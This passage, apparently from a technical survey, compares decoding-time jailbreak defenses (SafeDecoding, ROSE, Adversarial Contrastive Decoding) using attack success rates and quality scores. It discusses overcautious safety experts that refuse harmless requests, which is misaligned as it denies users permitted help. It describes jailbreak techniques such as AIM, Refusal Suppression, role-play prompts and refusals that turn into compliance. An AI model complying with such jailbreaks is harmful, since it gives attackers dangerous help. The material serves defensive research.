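| AdvBench, plain | 8% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 28% → 2% | 80% → 18% | 90% → 66% |
| HEx-PHI, plain | 17% → 1% | 2% → 1% | 37% → 1% | 55% → 16% | 89% → 51% |

SafeDecoding made Vicuna much more resistant to jailbreaks. The attack success rates come from phrase matching, which can be badly wrong, but GPT-4 also scored Vicuna's replies as much less harmful. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average harmfulness score fell from 4.70 to 1.12 under GCG and from 3.62 to 1.08 under DeepInception. One of the PAIR prompts asked Vicuna to play the hero of a video game called "Cyber Infiltrator" and write a tutorial on breaking into government databases. With SafeDecoding, Vicuna began its reply with "As an AI language model" and declined.

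Small differences in the table mean little, because 4% of 50 prompts is two prompts. Even zero successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

Llama 2 had less to gain because most of the attacks rarely worked on it even without a defense. That may be partly due to its system prompt, which explicitly forbids harmful content. The prompts for Vicuna and Guanaco only ask for "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", and Falcon had no system prompt. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that system prompts can significantly affect both attacks and defenses. Guanaco's 2% under DeepInception makes it look safer than it was, since many of those replies combined a refusal phrase with harmful content.

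Dolphin is the clear exception. DeepInception succeeded every time with or without the defense, and its average harmful score rose from 3.04 to 3.60. PAIR still succeeded 64% of the time. Even undisguised AdvBench requests succeeded 66% of the time, though their harmful score of 1.84 suggests that many of those replies did little harm. The comparison is also less reliable than for the other models, because Xu and colleagues mark Dolphin's defended results for GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR as using prompts made for Llama 2, but not its undefended results. If the labels are accurate, some of the apparent improvement may come from weaker prompts.

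The SafeDecoding paper nevertheless presents Dolphin as evidence that the method is effective even on an uncensored model. The method reduced seven of the eight rates, some by more than half. But it still let through at least half of the undisguised requests in HEx-PHI and AdvBench, so an operator could hardly rely on it.

One possible explanation is the candidate set. SafeDecoding strengthens refusal tokens that the target already ranks fairly high, and a model tuned never to refuse may rank them too low for them to enter the set. The 72 refusals, collected under an unusual system prompt, may also not have been enough to make a good expert out of Dolphin. Xu and colleagues did not test Dolphin's expert by itself, so their results cannot separate the two explanations. Either way, the method seems to depend on the target's existing safety training.

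The researchers also report no attack optimized against the target and expert together, so we don't know how well SafeDecoding would work against an attacker who knows about it. They expect that new attacks may try to bypass the method and suggest choosing α and the number of guided tokens at random to make this harder, but they did not test this suggestion.

### Ordinary answers, and speed

Xu and colleagues also measured the quality of ordinary answers with MT-Bench, which scores how well a model follows instructions in eight areas, including writing, math and coding, on a scale from 1 to 10. To measure speed, they divided the average time per token with a defense by the average time without it.

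The SafeDecoding paper compares its method with six other defenses. The table lists SafeDecoding alongside the three that have results on all the measures. Self-Examination prompts the model to check whether its answer is harmful and replaces the answer if it is. Paraphrase uses GPT-3.5 to reword the prompt before it reaches the target model. In-Context Demonstration (ICD) adds an example of a refused request to the prompt. The attack success rates are unweighted averages over the six attacks, calculated from the published figures.

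| Defense | Vicuna: ASR | Vicuna: MT-Bench | Vicuna: time | Llama 2: ASR | Llama 2: MT-Bench | Llama 2: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 6.70 | 1.00 | 10.3% | 6.38 | 1.00 |
| Self-Examination | 24.0% | 6.48 | 1.18 | 2.3% | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| Paraphrase | 51.0% | 5.76 | 1.80 | 5.8% | 5.52 | 2.15 |
| ICD | 64.8% | 6.81 | 1.01 | 0.0% | 3.96 | 1.01 |
| SafeDecoding | 3.7% | 6.63 | 1.07 | 0.7% | 6.07 | 1.03 |

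On Vicuna, SafeDecoding was far safer than the six other defenses, with almost no loss in quality. Part of the gap comes from the DeepInception attack, which succeeded at least 88% of the time against each of the others. The only defense that beat SafeDecoding on any single attack was a filter that rejects prompts with unusually high perplexity. It stopped every GCG prompt, because these contain gibberish, but none from the other five attacks.

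SafeDecoding had a different advantage on Llama 2, where it was the only one of the four defenses to combine a very low attack success rate with an MT-Bench score close to the original. ICD was marginally safer, blocking every attack, but it cut the MT-Bench score by more than a third. Self-Examination left the model nearly useless, probably because Llama 2 labeled many harmless answers as harmful.

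SafeDecoding slightly lowered the quality of the models' answers. The MT-Bench score fell by 1% on Vicuna and 5% on Llama 2. On Just-Eval, a set of 800 instructions with answers rated from 1 to 5, the average fell from 4.34 to 4.30 on Vicuna and from 4.45 to 4.32 on Llama 2. Helpfulness and depth fell most, by about 4% to 5%, while Vicuna's answers became slightly clearer and more factual.

Both tests consist largely of ordinary tasks, so they would reveal little about whether the defended model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. An expert trained only to refuse is most likely to make mistakes on such questions. Xu and colleagues report no test for over-refusal, and they measured quality only on Vicuna and Llama 2.

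The time overhead was low, at 7% on Vicuna and 3% on Llama 2, because only two tokens in each answer require both models. If a guided token takes twice as long as a normal one, guidance adds 2% to the time for a 100-token answer and 10% for a 20-token refusal, plus the time the expert takes to process the prompt. The measurements covered 10 harmful prompts from each attack and 20 harmless ones, so the overhead might be smaller for a service that gives mostly long, ordinary answers. Memory overhead can also be low, because a LoRA expert can share the target's weights and add only its own small matrices.

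### Why not use the expert alone?

If fine-tuning produces a model that refuses attacks, a developer might simply put that model into service. Xu and colleagues tested this on Vicuna.

| Setup | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | DeepInception | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna without defense | 100% | 88% | 88% | 100% | 6.70 |
| Expert alone | 8% | 8% | 18% | 0% | 3.46 |
| SafeDecoding | 4% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 6.63 |

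The expert's MT-Bench score, in the last column, is barely half the original's, and its Just-Eval rating for helpfulness fell from 4.25 to 2.61. Xu and colleagues report that it tends to refuse even harmless requests, as one would expect after training only on refusals.

The paper also concludes that fine-tuning alone does not protect well enough, but the evidence for this is weaker. The expert stopped most attacks, and GPT-4 rated its replies about as harmless as SafeDecoding's, with average scores of 1.04 to 1.34 for the expert and 1.08 to 1.22 for SafeDecoding. The only sizable gap is for PAIR, where nine prompts succeeded against the expert and two against SafeDecoding. If that gap is real, the high mixing weight could explain it, because at α = 3 SafeDecoding can turn an expert's slight shift toward refusal into an actual refusal, as in the hesitant case above.

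Why SafeDecoding does not inherit the expert's excessive caution is less clear. If the expert confidently began its answers to harmless questions with a refusal token, and that token were a candidate, a weight of 3 would make the refusal even more likely. The nearly unchanged MT-Bench score means that this seldom happened. The target may sometimes have ranked the refusal tokens too low to become candidates. At other times, the expert may have started normally and gone wrong only later in the answer, after SafeDecoding had switched to the target alone. The drop in the expert's rating for depth, from 3.92 to 2.32, is compatible with the second possibility, but a short refusal would lower depth as well. The study does not report how often the expert refuses within its first two tokens, a count that would settle the question.

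Another option is to use the expert as a classifier and have the target answer only the requests that the expert classifies as harmless. This would leave the answers to harmless requests unchanged as long as the classifications were correct, but the expert often misclassified requests.

| Setup | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | DeepInception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, expert as classifier | 30% | 70% | 8% | 98% |
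| Vicuna, SafeDecoding | 4% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Llama 2, expert as classifier | 32% | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Llama 2, SafeDecoding | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

The results for Llama 2 are identical to those without a defense. Its expert often responded to the request in the prompt instead of classifying the prompt as instructed. For Vicuna, Xu and colleagues say the classifier misjudges some attacks because they are stealthy.

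The DeepInception results show that stealth cannot be the whole explanation. When Vicuna's expert answered these prompts, every reply contained a refusal phrase, but when the same expert classified them, 98% of the attacks got through. Fine-tuning on 72 examples had taught it to refuse harmful requests, and evidently that training did not transfer to classifying them. SafeDecoding uses the expert for the task it was trained on and reads the result from its probabilities. A classifier trained on labeled prompts might do much better, so the comparison is weak evidence about classifiers in general.

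### One expert for several models

Making an expert takes less than a minute, but each target model needs its own. For the final version of the paper, Xu and colleagues tried to train one expert that would work with several models. They fine-tuned Vicuna on responses collected from different models so that it would learn how each one tends to begin. They then used this universal expert to guide Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco.

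| Target and expert | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | DeepInception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, own expert | 4% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Vicuna, universal expert | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Llama 2, own expert | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Llama 2, universal expert | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Guanaco, own expert | 18% | 10% | 6% | 2% |
| Guanaco, universal expert | 20% | 6% | 8% | 6% |

The universal expert worked about as well as the individual ones. Where it did better, the researchers credit its larger and more varied training data, but no rate in the table differed by more than four percentage points, or about two prompts. They give no MT-Bench or Just-Eval scores for it, so its effect on ordinary answers is unknown.

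The three targets were also an easy case because they all descend from Meta's Llama models and divide text into the same tokens, so their probabilities can be combined directly. The test did not include Falcon, which has a different vocabulary. It also excluded Dolphin, which shares the Llama vocabulary and might have benefited most, because an expert built from a model with safety training would not depend on refusals elicited from Dolphin itself.

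Sharing an expert also gives up the memory savings. An expert made from Vicuna cannot reuse Llama 2's weights, so an operator must keep a second 7-billion-parameter model loaded to guide two tokens per reply. In the February version of their paper, Xu and colleagues mentioned work on a variant that would reduce the training required by learning from examples in the prompt, but they removed this from the final version.

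## Contrasting a safe prompt with a harmful one in the same model, 2024

A single model can produce both sets of predictions by running under two system prompts. ROSE (Reverse Prompt Contrastive Decoding) uses one prompt that asks for safe behavior and one that asks for harmful behavior. Zhong and colleagues released it in February 2024, the same month as SafeDecoding, and it needs no training. Adversarial Contrastive Decoding, released in June, replaces the handwritten prompts with learned ones that take less than three minutes to train. Both methods compare the two sets of predictions at every token of the reply, whereas SafeDecoding uses its expert for only two tokens.

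### One request, two system prompts

At each step, ROSE runs the user's request through the model twice, once below the safe system prompt and once below the reverse prompt. It then takes the most probable token of

softmax(z_safe − α·z_reverse)

where z_safe and z_reverse are the logits under the two prompts and α is the mixing weight. This is the formula of Instructive Decoding, with the distortion moved from the task instruction to the system prompt. ROSE appends the chosen token to both texts before the next step. The model therefore never writes out the harmful reply that the reverse prompt asks for. It only predicts how a harmful assistant would continue the actual reply.

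Zhong and colleagues used Llama 2's system prompt as the safe prompt for every model and tried three reverse prompts. For the first, ChatGPT replaced words in the safe prompt with random ones, which turned the assistant into a "polka-dotted, acrobatic, and pineapple-scented juggler". The second replaced the key words with their opposites, making the assistant unhelpful, disrespectful and dishonest. The third, a freer manual rewrite, described an assistant that "cannot disobey any commands" and ignores religious, moral and legal constraints. For comparison, the researchers also subtracted the predictions the model made without any system prompt.

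The table shows Alpaca-7B's results on two multiple-choice tests. CValues has 1,712 questions in Chinese about responsible behavior, and SafetyBench has 11,435 questions in Chinese and English on seven safety topics.

| Subtracted predictions | CValues | SafetyBench, Chinese | SafetyBench, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary decoding) | 68.8% | 56.4% | 60.2% |
| No system prompt | 71.4% | 53.6% | 55.1% |
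| Random words | 71.7% | 56.4% | 59.6% |
| Opposite words | 72.1% | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Manual rewrite | 72.5% | 57.6% | 60.7% |

The manual rewrite did best on all three measures and became the default. Subtracting its predictions added 3.7 points on CValues, but much of that gain did not depend on a harmful prompt. Subtracting predictions made with the juggler prompt, which asks for nothing harmful, added 2.9 points, and subtracting those made with no system prompt added 2.6. The subtraction therefore probably helped by amplifying the effect of the safe prompt.

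On SafetyBench, the harmful wording mattered more. Omitting the system prompt lowered the English score by 5 points. Zhong and colleagues describe all three reverse prompts as consistently better than ordinary decoding, but random words did not improve either SafetyBench score.

The exact wording of a harmful prompt seems to matter less. ChatGPT rewrote the manual prompt in eight ways, and every version beat ordinary decoding on CValues with Vicuna-7B by a similar margin.

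### How a nonsense token can win

Suppose a jailbreak has given "Sure" a slightly higher logit than "Sorry" under the safe prompt. The logits below are invented, and "Banana" stands for any token that makes no sense as the first word of a response.

| Token | Safe prompt | Reverse prompt | Score at α = 0.3 | Score at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 5.0 | 7.0 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Sorry | 4.5 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
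| Banana | −2.0 | −12.0 | 1.6 | 4.0 |

ROSE uses α = 0.5 by default for written replies. "Sure" then scores 5.0 − 0.5 × 7.0 = 1.5, and "Sorry" scores 4.5 − 0.5 × 2.0 = 3.5. The refusal now scores higher because the reverse prompt makes "Sure" much more likely than "Sorry", so more is subtracted from the score for "Sure". In this example, any α above 0.1 would be enough to produce the refusal.

However, "Banana" scores −2.0 − 0.5 × (−12.0) = 4.0, so the reply begins with "Banana". If these three tokens were the whole vocabulary, the safe prompt alone would give "Banana" a probability of 0.06%, and the subtraction would raise it to 59%. "Banana" scores highest because the reverse prompt makes it even less likely than the safe prompt does.

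ROSE has no plausibility rule to prevent this. The rule from Contrastive Decoding would remove every token whose logit under the safe prompt is more than 2.3 below the highest. It would remove "Banana", which is 7.0 below, and keep "Sorry", which is 0.5 below.

A smaller α also reduces the risk. "Banana" trails "Sorry" by 6.5 under the safe prompt and by 14 under the reverse prompt. It scores higher than "Sorry" only if the second gap is more than 1/α times the first. The second gap must therefore exceed 13 at α = 0.5 and 21.7 at α = 0.3, so 14 is enough only at α = 0.5. The two gaps should rarely differ this much, since the same model makes both sets of predictions for the same request. But ROSE chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and a bad choice stays in the text and affects what follows.

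### When the two prompts agree

On a harmless request, the two prompts may lead to nearly the same predictions. If both give a token the logit z, its score is

z − αz = (1 − α)z

For any α below 1, this keeps the tokens in the same order, so greedy decoding makes the same choice, but it shrinks the gaps between their scores. At α = 0.5 every gap is halved, which has the same effect as setting the temperature to 2. A token that leads its rival by three points would be about 4.5 times as likely to be chosen, instead of about 20 times. With sampling, ordinary answers would become more erratic unless the operator lowered the temperature. Both ROSE and Adversarial Contrastive Decoding were tested with greedy decoding, which avoids this problem.

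At α = 1, all tokens on which the prompts agree score zero. Above 1, the order of these tokens reverses, so the least likely one scores highest. This probably explains a result from Zhong and colleagues, who tested Alpaca-7B on CValues with α from −0.5 to 1.1. Accuracy rose steadily up to α = 0.7 but was lower at 1.1. They chose 0.7 for multiple-choice questions and 0.5 for written replies.

Rearranging the formula shows how strong these settings are:

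z_safe − α·z_reverse = (1 − α) · [z_safe + (α / (1 − α)) · (z_safe − z_reverse)]

The expression in square brackets is the DExperts formula, with the safe prompt as both target and expert and the reverse prompt as anti-expert. The factor in front does not affect greedy decoding, so an α of 0.5 is equivalent to a DExperts weight of 1, and 0.7 to a weight of about 2.3. At 0.9 the weight would be 9, so small increases in α near the top of the range have large effects.

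### ROSE on safety tests

ROSE improved scores on multiple-choice questions slightly but consistently. The average SafetyBench score rose for all ten models tested, in both languages, by a mean of about 1.1 points. On CValues, Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-7B and Chinese-Alpaca-7B gained between 2.9 and 3.9 points. Two chat models already trained on human preferences gained far less. InternLM-chat-7B rose by 0.6 points and Qwen-chat-7B by 0.06, which is one question out of 1,712.

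These tests measure whether a model can pick out a safe answer, not whether it refuses to write a harmful one. To test written replies, Zhong and colleagues gave models three sets of harmful questions and had ChatGPT judge the replies. The table gives the share of safe replies with the safe prompt alone, the manual reverse prompt alone, and ROSE.

| Model and test | Safe prompt | Reverse prompt | ROSE |
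|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, DangerousQA | 69.0% | 24.0% | 76.5% |
| Alpaca-7B, HarmfulQA | 66.7% | 36.8% | 75.5% |
| Alpaca-7B, XSTest (unsafe prompts) | 76.5% | 63.0% | 88.0% |
| Alpaca-13B, DangerousQA | 71.5% | 18.0% | 85.0% |
| Alpaca-13B, HarmfulQA | 60.3% | 26.4% | 74.3% |
| Alpaca-13B, XSTest (unsafe prompts) | 74.5% | 47.0% | 85.5% |

The gains of 7.5 to 14 points from the subtraction are substantial, but the safe prompt had a much larger effect. Without any system prompt, Alpaca-7B gave safe replies to 25% of the DangerousQA questions, about the same as with the reverse prompt. The safe prompt added 44 points, and the subtraction added 7.5 more.

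On CValues, the reverse prompts that lowered the score most when the model followed them also gave the largest gains when ROSE subtracted them. Zhong and colleagues conclude that ROSE works better when the reverse prompt draws out more harmful behavior, which makes sense because a prompt that the model ignores leaves nothing useful to subtract. However, a model with strong safety training might respond to an openly harmful system prompt by refusing more firmly, and the subtraction would then make a refusal less likely. ROSE still raised the CValues score of the chat version of Llama-2-7B from 75.8% to 79.6%, but that test does not involve refusals.

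The researchers also had ChatGPT judge which reply better refused a harmful question, the one from ROSE or the one from ordinary decoding. ROSE won more often than it lost for both sizes of Alpaca and Vicuna on all four sets of questions. Human raters reached nearly the same verdict on Alpaca-7B's 200 DangerousQA replies.

The only jailbreak test used the same kind of comparison. Zhong and colleagues placed a widely used jailbreak prompt before each question and tested Llama 2's chat model and Safety-LLaMA, a Llama model fine-tuned on safety examples. ROSE had the better win rate with both models, but the researchers did not report an attack success rate. A win rate doesn't measure how often the jailbreak worked, because ROSE could win every comparison by refusing more firmly when the model would have refused anyway, or by giving less harmful answers that still helped the attacker.

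ROSE did not noticeably hurt performance on general tasks. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, changed by no more than 0.2 points for Alpaca-7B and Vicuna-7B. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers to ordinary instructions, the win rate rose from 37.3% to 43.2% for Alpaca and from 48.2% to 52.8% for Vicuna. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the reverse prompt also leads to poor answers to ordinary requests. The manual version of that prompt describes an unhelpful assistant that may share false information, so subtracting its predictions could well make answers more helpful.

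Over-refusal is the main gap in the evidence. XSTest contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that a well-calibrated model should answer, many of which merely sound dangerous. The paper's appendix describes the safe prompts and includes instructions for a judge to sort replies into compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. But Zhong and colleagues report results only for the unsafe prompts, where more refusals count as an improvement. Readers therefore can't tell from these results whether ROSE became better at recognizing harmful requests or only refused more often.

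### Learning both prompts

Zhao and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wanted a sharper contrast than handwritten prompts provide. Their method, Adversarial Contrastive Decoding, learns two prompts for each target model: a Safeguarding Prompt that encourages refusals and an Adversarial Prompt that encourages the model to answer anything.

The safe and harmful prompts are both soft prompts, which consist of numbers instead of words. A language model turns each token of its input into a vector before processing it, and in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that vector has 4,096 numbers. Zhao and colleagues convert a handwritten safe prompt and a handwritten harmful one into vectors, then adjust the vectors by gradient descent while keeping the model's weights fixed. The resulting prompts need not correspond to any words, so a user could not type them in.

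ChatGPT wrote 100 safe and 100 unsafe requests for the training data. Llama-2-uncensored, a model fine-tuned without safety examples, answered each one under a safe prompt, a harmful prompt and no system prompt. This produced 600 request-response pairs, which the paper calls anchor data. ChatGPT then labeled each response as a refusal or an acceptance. With 16 pairs per update and five passes through the data, training one prompt takes about 190 updates.

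A loss function measures how far the model's predictions are from the desired ones, and training adjusts the soft prompt to reduce it. The loss for the Safeguarding Prompt is

L_SP = L_p + L_n + L_r

In each term, P is the probability that the model gives to the next token of a training response, given the soft prompt, the request and the response so far. The terms cover different parts of the data:

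- L_p is the average of −log P over refusals of harmful requests. It is small when the model considers the refusal likely: about 0.1 for a token with a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 for a token with a probability of 0.1.
- L_n is the average of −log(1 − P) over answers that comply with harmful requests. Here the values are the other way round, 2.3 at a probability of 0.9 and 0.1 at a probability of 0.1, so training makes those answers less likely.
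- L_r is the average of −log P over responses to safe requests. It keeps the prompt from teaching the model to refuse everything.

The loss for the Adversarial Prompt swaps the data for the first two terms, so it rewards compliance with harmful requests and penalizes refusals. The third term still uses the same safe requests. This encourages the model to make matching predictions under both prompts when a request is harmless, so that the subtraction leaves greedy choices unchanged.

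A weakness of the loss is that a third of the responses to safe requests come from the model under a harmful system prompt, and Zhao and colleagues don't describe any step that removes bad ones.

At each token the model generates, the method computes z_SP − α·z_AP, usually with α = 0.5. This is ROSE's formula with learned prompts, and like ROSE, the method has no plausibility rule. When Zhao and colleagues varied α, safety first rose and then fell, and they recommend 0.4 or 0.5.

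Xu and colleagues argued that a safety expert should learn from the target model's own refusals. The source of the responses seems to matter less for soft prompts. Zhao and colleagues generated anchor data with three models and used each set to train prompts for two target models. Between 90% and 100% of the replies were harmless in every combination.

### More harmless replies

The main test covered seven models and used no jailbreaks, only 100 harmful requests from each of five sets. The table gives the average harmless rate (HLR) for the handwritten safe prompt alone, for two kinds of contrast between handwritten prompts, and for the learned prompts.

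| Model | Safe prompt alone | Safe minus no prompt | Safe minus harmful | Learned prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-uncensored-7B | 50.4% | 86.2% | 84.4% | 92.2% |
| Llama-3-uncensored-8B | 72.0% | 91.2% | 85.6% | 98.6% |
| Bloom-7B | 41.6% | 60.2% | 56.2% | 75.6% |
| Guanaco-7B | 72.6% | 81.4% | 83.0% | 92.2% |
| Guanaco-13B | 78.6% | 85.2% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 92.2% | 97.6% | 97.2% | 97.2% |
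| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 92.4% | 95.8% | 96.0% | 97.2% |
| Average | 71.4% | 85.4% | 84.4% | 92.4% |

The learned prompts raised the average by 21 points over the safe prompt alone. Subtracting the predictions that the model makes with no system prompt achieved two-thirds of that gain without any training. This did slightly better on average than subtracting the predictions made with a handwritten harmful prompt, although the harmful prompt had done better in ROSE's tests on Alpaca-7B. The learned prompts helped most with weakly protected models. On Vicuna-13B, they performed the same as the handwritten pair.

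Zhao and colleagues also tested two jailbreak prompts on Mistral-7B-Instruct, with requests from AdvBench. AIM has the model play an amoral chatbot invented by Machiavelli. Refusal Suppression forbids apologies, disclaimers and words such as "cannot" and "unfortunately".

| Jailbreak | HLR, safe prompt alone | HLR, learned prompts | ASR, safe prompt alone | ASR, learned prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
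| AIM | 21% | 75% | 78% | 23% |
| Refusal Suppression | 44% | 96% | 41% | 2% |

This ASR covers only requests that the model answered safely before the jailbreak, and the contrast also changes which requests those are, so HLR gives a clearer comparison. HLR also improved greatly, though a quarter of the replies to AIM were still harmful. Zhao and colleagues explain the effect by describing the Adversarial Prompt as itself a jailbreak, whose influence the method subtracts. This is plausible, but two fixed prompts on one model are a narrow test. It included no automated attack such as GCG or AutoDAN, and nobody looked for a jailbreak that would work against the learned prompts.

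The conference version of the paper, retitled *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), adds comparisons, including one with SafeDecoding on three of the sets of harmful requests. For Llama-2-uncensored, the HLR was 93% to 96% with the learned prompts and 69% to 80% with SafeDecoding. For Llama-3-uncensored, the ranges were 98% to 100% and 84% to 97%. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attribute SafeDecoding's lower scores to its expert, which cannot become safe enough when the target has little safety training. This fits SafeDecoding's poor results on Dolphin. But the comparison used undisguised requests and uncensored models, so it is weak evidence about which method is better at stopping jailbreaks on a normal chat model. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 already scored 98% or more on these requests, so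 the learned prompts had almost no room to improve them.

### How much the safe prompt contributes

Zhao and colleagues tried replacing one or both of the learned prompts. The table combines these results with those for the handwritten prompts, averaged over AdvBench, Malicious Instruct and HarmfulQA.

| Main prompt | Subtracted prompt | HLR, Llama-2-uncensored | HLR, Llama-3-uncensored |
|---|---|---|---|
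| Handwritten safe | Nothing subtracted | 46% | 72% |
| Handwritten safe | No system prompt | 88% | 91% |
| Handwritten safe | Handwritten harmful | 82% | 86% |
| Handwritten safe | Learned harmful | 84% | 90% |
| Learned safe | No system prompt | 79% | 97% |
| Learned safe | Handwritten harmful | 88% | 98% |
| Learned safe | Learned harmful | 95% | 99% |
| No system prompt | Learned harmful | 17% | 17% |

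In the last row, the method subtracts predictions made with the same learned harmful prompt as in the full version, but takes its main predictions from the model without a system prompt. On AdvBench alone, the HLR for Llama-2-uncensored fell from 96% to 18%, so subtracting harmful predictions is not enough by itself. Zhang and colleagues explain that these models are unsafe both without a system prompt and with the learned harmful one, so the contrast between the two is weak. When two sets of predictions rank the tokens in nearly the same order, the subtraction changes few choices and the model keeps complying.

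Both prompts contribute to the defense. With the handwritten safe prompt, subtracting the learned harmful one raised the HLR from 46% to 84% for Llama-2-uncensored. The safe prompt must first make refusals reasonably likely, and the subtraction can then make them more likely than the alternatives. The sentiment experiment with DExperts showed a similar limitation.

How much the harmful prompt contributes to the gain is less clear. With the handwritten safe prompt, the choice of what to subtract made little difference, and using no system prompt worked best for both models. With the learned safe prompt, the learned harmful prompt added 16 points over no system prompt for Llama-2-uncensored, but only 2 for Llama-3-uncensored. The benefit of learning a harmful prompt seems to depend on the target model. Each average covers 300 replies, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

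Zhao and colleagues also ran the learned safe prompt without subtracting anything and found it safer than the handwritten one. An operator could use it this way with almost no extra computation, so it is an important baseline for the method.

### Effects on ordinary answers

To test performance on general tasks, Zhao and colleagues used 100 instructions from AlpacaEval and 100 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The two uncensored Llama models did about as well as before or slightly better. Guanaco-7B's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 92% to 85%, and its share of truthful answers fell from 47% to 45%. With only 100 examples per test, these differences could be due to chance.

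Zhao and colleagues did not measure over-refusal either. They print two harmless requests, one for help with handwriting and one asking why chameleons change color, and the defended models answered both properly. Neither request sounds dangerous, so they are weak tests of excessive caution.

The printed refusals also show a small side effect. Asked for a letter inciting violence, Llama-2-uncensored refused and called such a letter "illegal and socially unbiased", which makes no sense. Training started from a safe prompt that asks for "socially unbiased" responses. Contrasting two prompts favors any token that the safe prompt makes more likely, which may include words the model merely copies from it.

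### Two passes for every token

Contrasting two prompts requires a pass through the model under each prompt for every token, so a 100-token reply needs 200 passes, compared with 102 under SafeDecoding. Both papers list the second input as a limitation, but neither reports how much time it adds.

For a single user, the two passes may take well under twice as long as one, because both use the same weights and a server can process them together as a batch of two. A busy server benefits less, because the second pass takes up capacity that could have gone to another user. The server also has to keep the model's intermediate results for two texts in memory, but it doesn't have to load a second model, as it would with DExperts or proxy-tuning.

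| Method | Preparation for each target | Passes for a 100-token reply | Extra weights while writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDecoding | Less than a minute of fine-tuning | 102 | A small LoRA expert |
| ROSE | None | 200 | None |
| Adversarial Contrastive Decoding | Less than 3 minutes of prompt training | 200 | Two soft prompts |

Many of the extra passes probably change nothing, because once a reply has opened with a refusal, the model is likely to continue it under either prompt. The later passes matter more when a reply starts harmlessly and turns harmful later, since the contrast can still change what the model writes. Neither paper tested stopping the contrast after the first few tokens.

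## How many opening tokens to change, and what happens after them, 2024 to 2026

SafeDecoding guides the first two tokens of a reply, while ROSE and Adversarial Contrastive Decoding adjust every token. The number of opening tokens a defense acts on is its intervention window, m. A short window adds little computation and leaves most of the answer to the target model, but it works only if the opening determines what follows. It often does, but some replies begin with a refusal and turn harmful a sentence later, after the defense has stopped acting.

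### The case for two tokens

Xu and colleagues argued against running SafeDecoding for the whole reply because it could make answers to harmless requests too cautious and would require both models for every token. Since the GCG attack needs only an affirmative opening to succeed, they reasoned that changing the first few words may also be enough for a defense.

Guiding fewer tokens clearly saves computation, but its effect on unnecessary refusals is harder to estimate. Each guided token adds some risk that the expert will turn an ordinary answer into a refusal. If that risk were 0.1% per token, the total would be 0.2% over two tokens and 26% over 300. This probably overstates the danger, since a model halfway through a recipe is unlikely to start refusing, but an expert trained only on refusals could still make the rest of the answer worse. Xu and colleagues report no quality scores for longer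 windows, so this part of their case rests on reasoning. ROSE acts on every token and did not noticeably hurt ordinary answers, but it does not use an expert trained only on refusals.

In tests on Vicuna, attack success and harmful scores fell as m, the number of opening tokens changed, increased. Both leveled off from m = 2, which became the default. The second token plausibly helps because a reply that opens with "I" can become either a refusal or an answer, and the next token settles which.

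Another experiment by Qi and colleagues also suggests that the opening is decisive. Fine-tuning the chat version of Llama-2-7B on 100 harmful examples raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 88.9%. When they repeated the training with a strong penalty on changes to the predictions for the reply's first five tokens and a weak one for later tokens, the rate rose to only 4.6%.

### Refusals that turn into answers

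Xu and colleagues also report a failure that a two-token window cannot prevent. In 31 of 250 responses, the model first rejected a harmful request and then complied. They call such cases rare, but this is about one in eight. They don't break the count down by model or attack.

Their printed example is Guanaco's reply to a layered story prompt from DeepInception. Guanaco apologizes and declines to write the story, but its next sentence begins "However, I can try to provide a general overview", and the reply goes on to describe the layers. The shift from refusing to complying comes at the 26th word, long after SafeDecoding has stopped and left the target model to generate text alone.

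Phrase matching counts such replies as refusals, which probably explains Guanaco's low attack success rate under DeepInception. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's replies to the same attack almost harmless on average, so few of them can have turned harmful after a refusal. Vicuna therefore had few reversals for a longer window to prevent, which limits what we can learn from the test of m. Guanaco would have been a better model for testing whether a longer window helps.

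A longer window might well help with reversals. The expert trained on complete refusals, so it has learned what usually follows "I am sorry, but I am not able to", and it may give "However" a lower probability than the target does. But the window would have to be more than ten times as long to reach the reversal in Guanaco's reply.

### How deep safety training goes

Qi and colleagues looked for the source of such weaknesses in the target model's own safety training. They compared chat models from the Llama and Gemma families with the base models from which they came. A jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo supplied a harmful answer to each of the 330 HEx-PHI requests. The researchers fed these answers to both models and measured how much their predictions differed at each position, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

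D = Σᵢ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the chat model's probability for token i, and qᵢ is the base model's. The divergence is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. Suppose only two tokens were possible. If the chat model gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the base model gave them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence would be about 1.76. If the chat model gave them 0.6 and 0.4 and the base model gave each 0.5, it would be about 0.02.

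In both families, the divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model's predictions for the rest of it were similar to the base model's. Qi and colleagues take this as evidence of shallow alignment.

This shortcut is possible because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppressing only the first token of a harmful answer can therefore make the whole answer very unlikely. Standard training methods do little to prevent this. People who write example replies have no reason to begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. When training rewards good replies, the model learns from its own text, and once it refuses reliably, it rarely writes a harmful opening that could be penalized.

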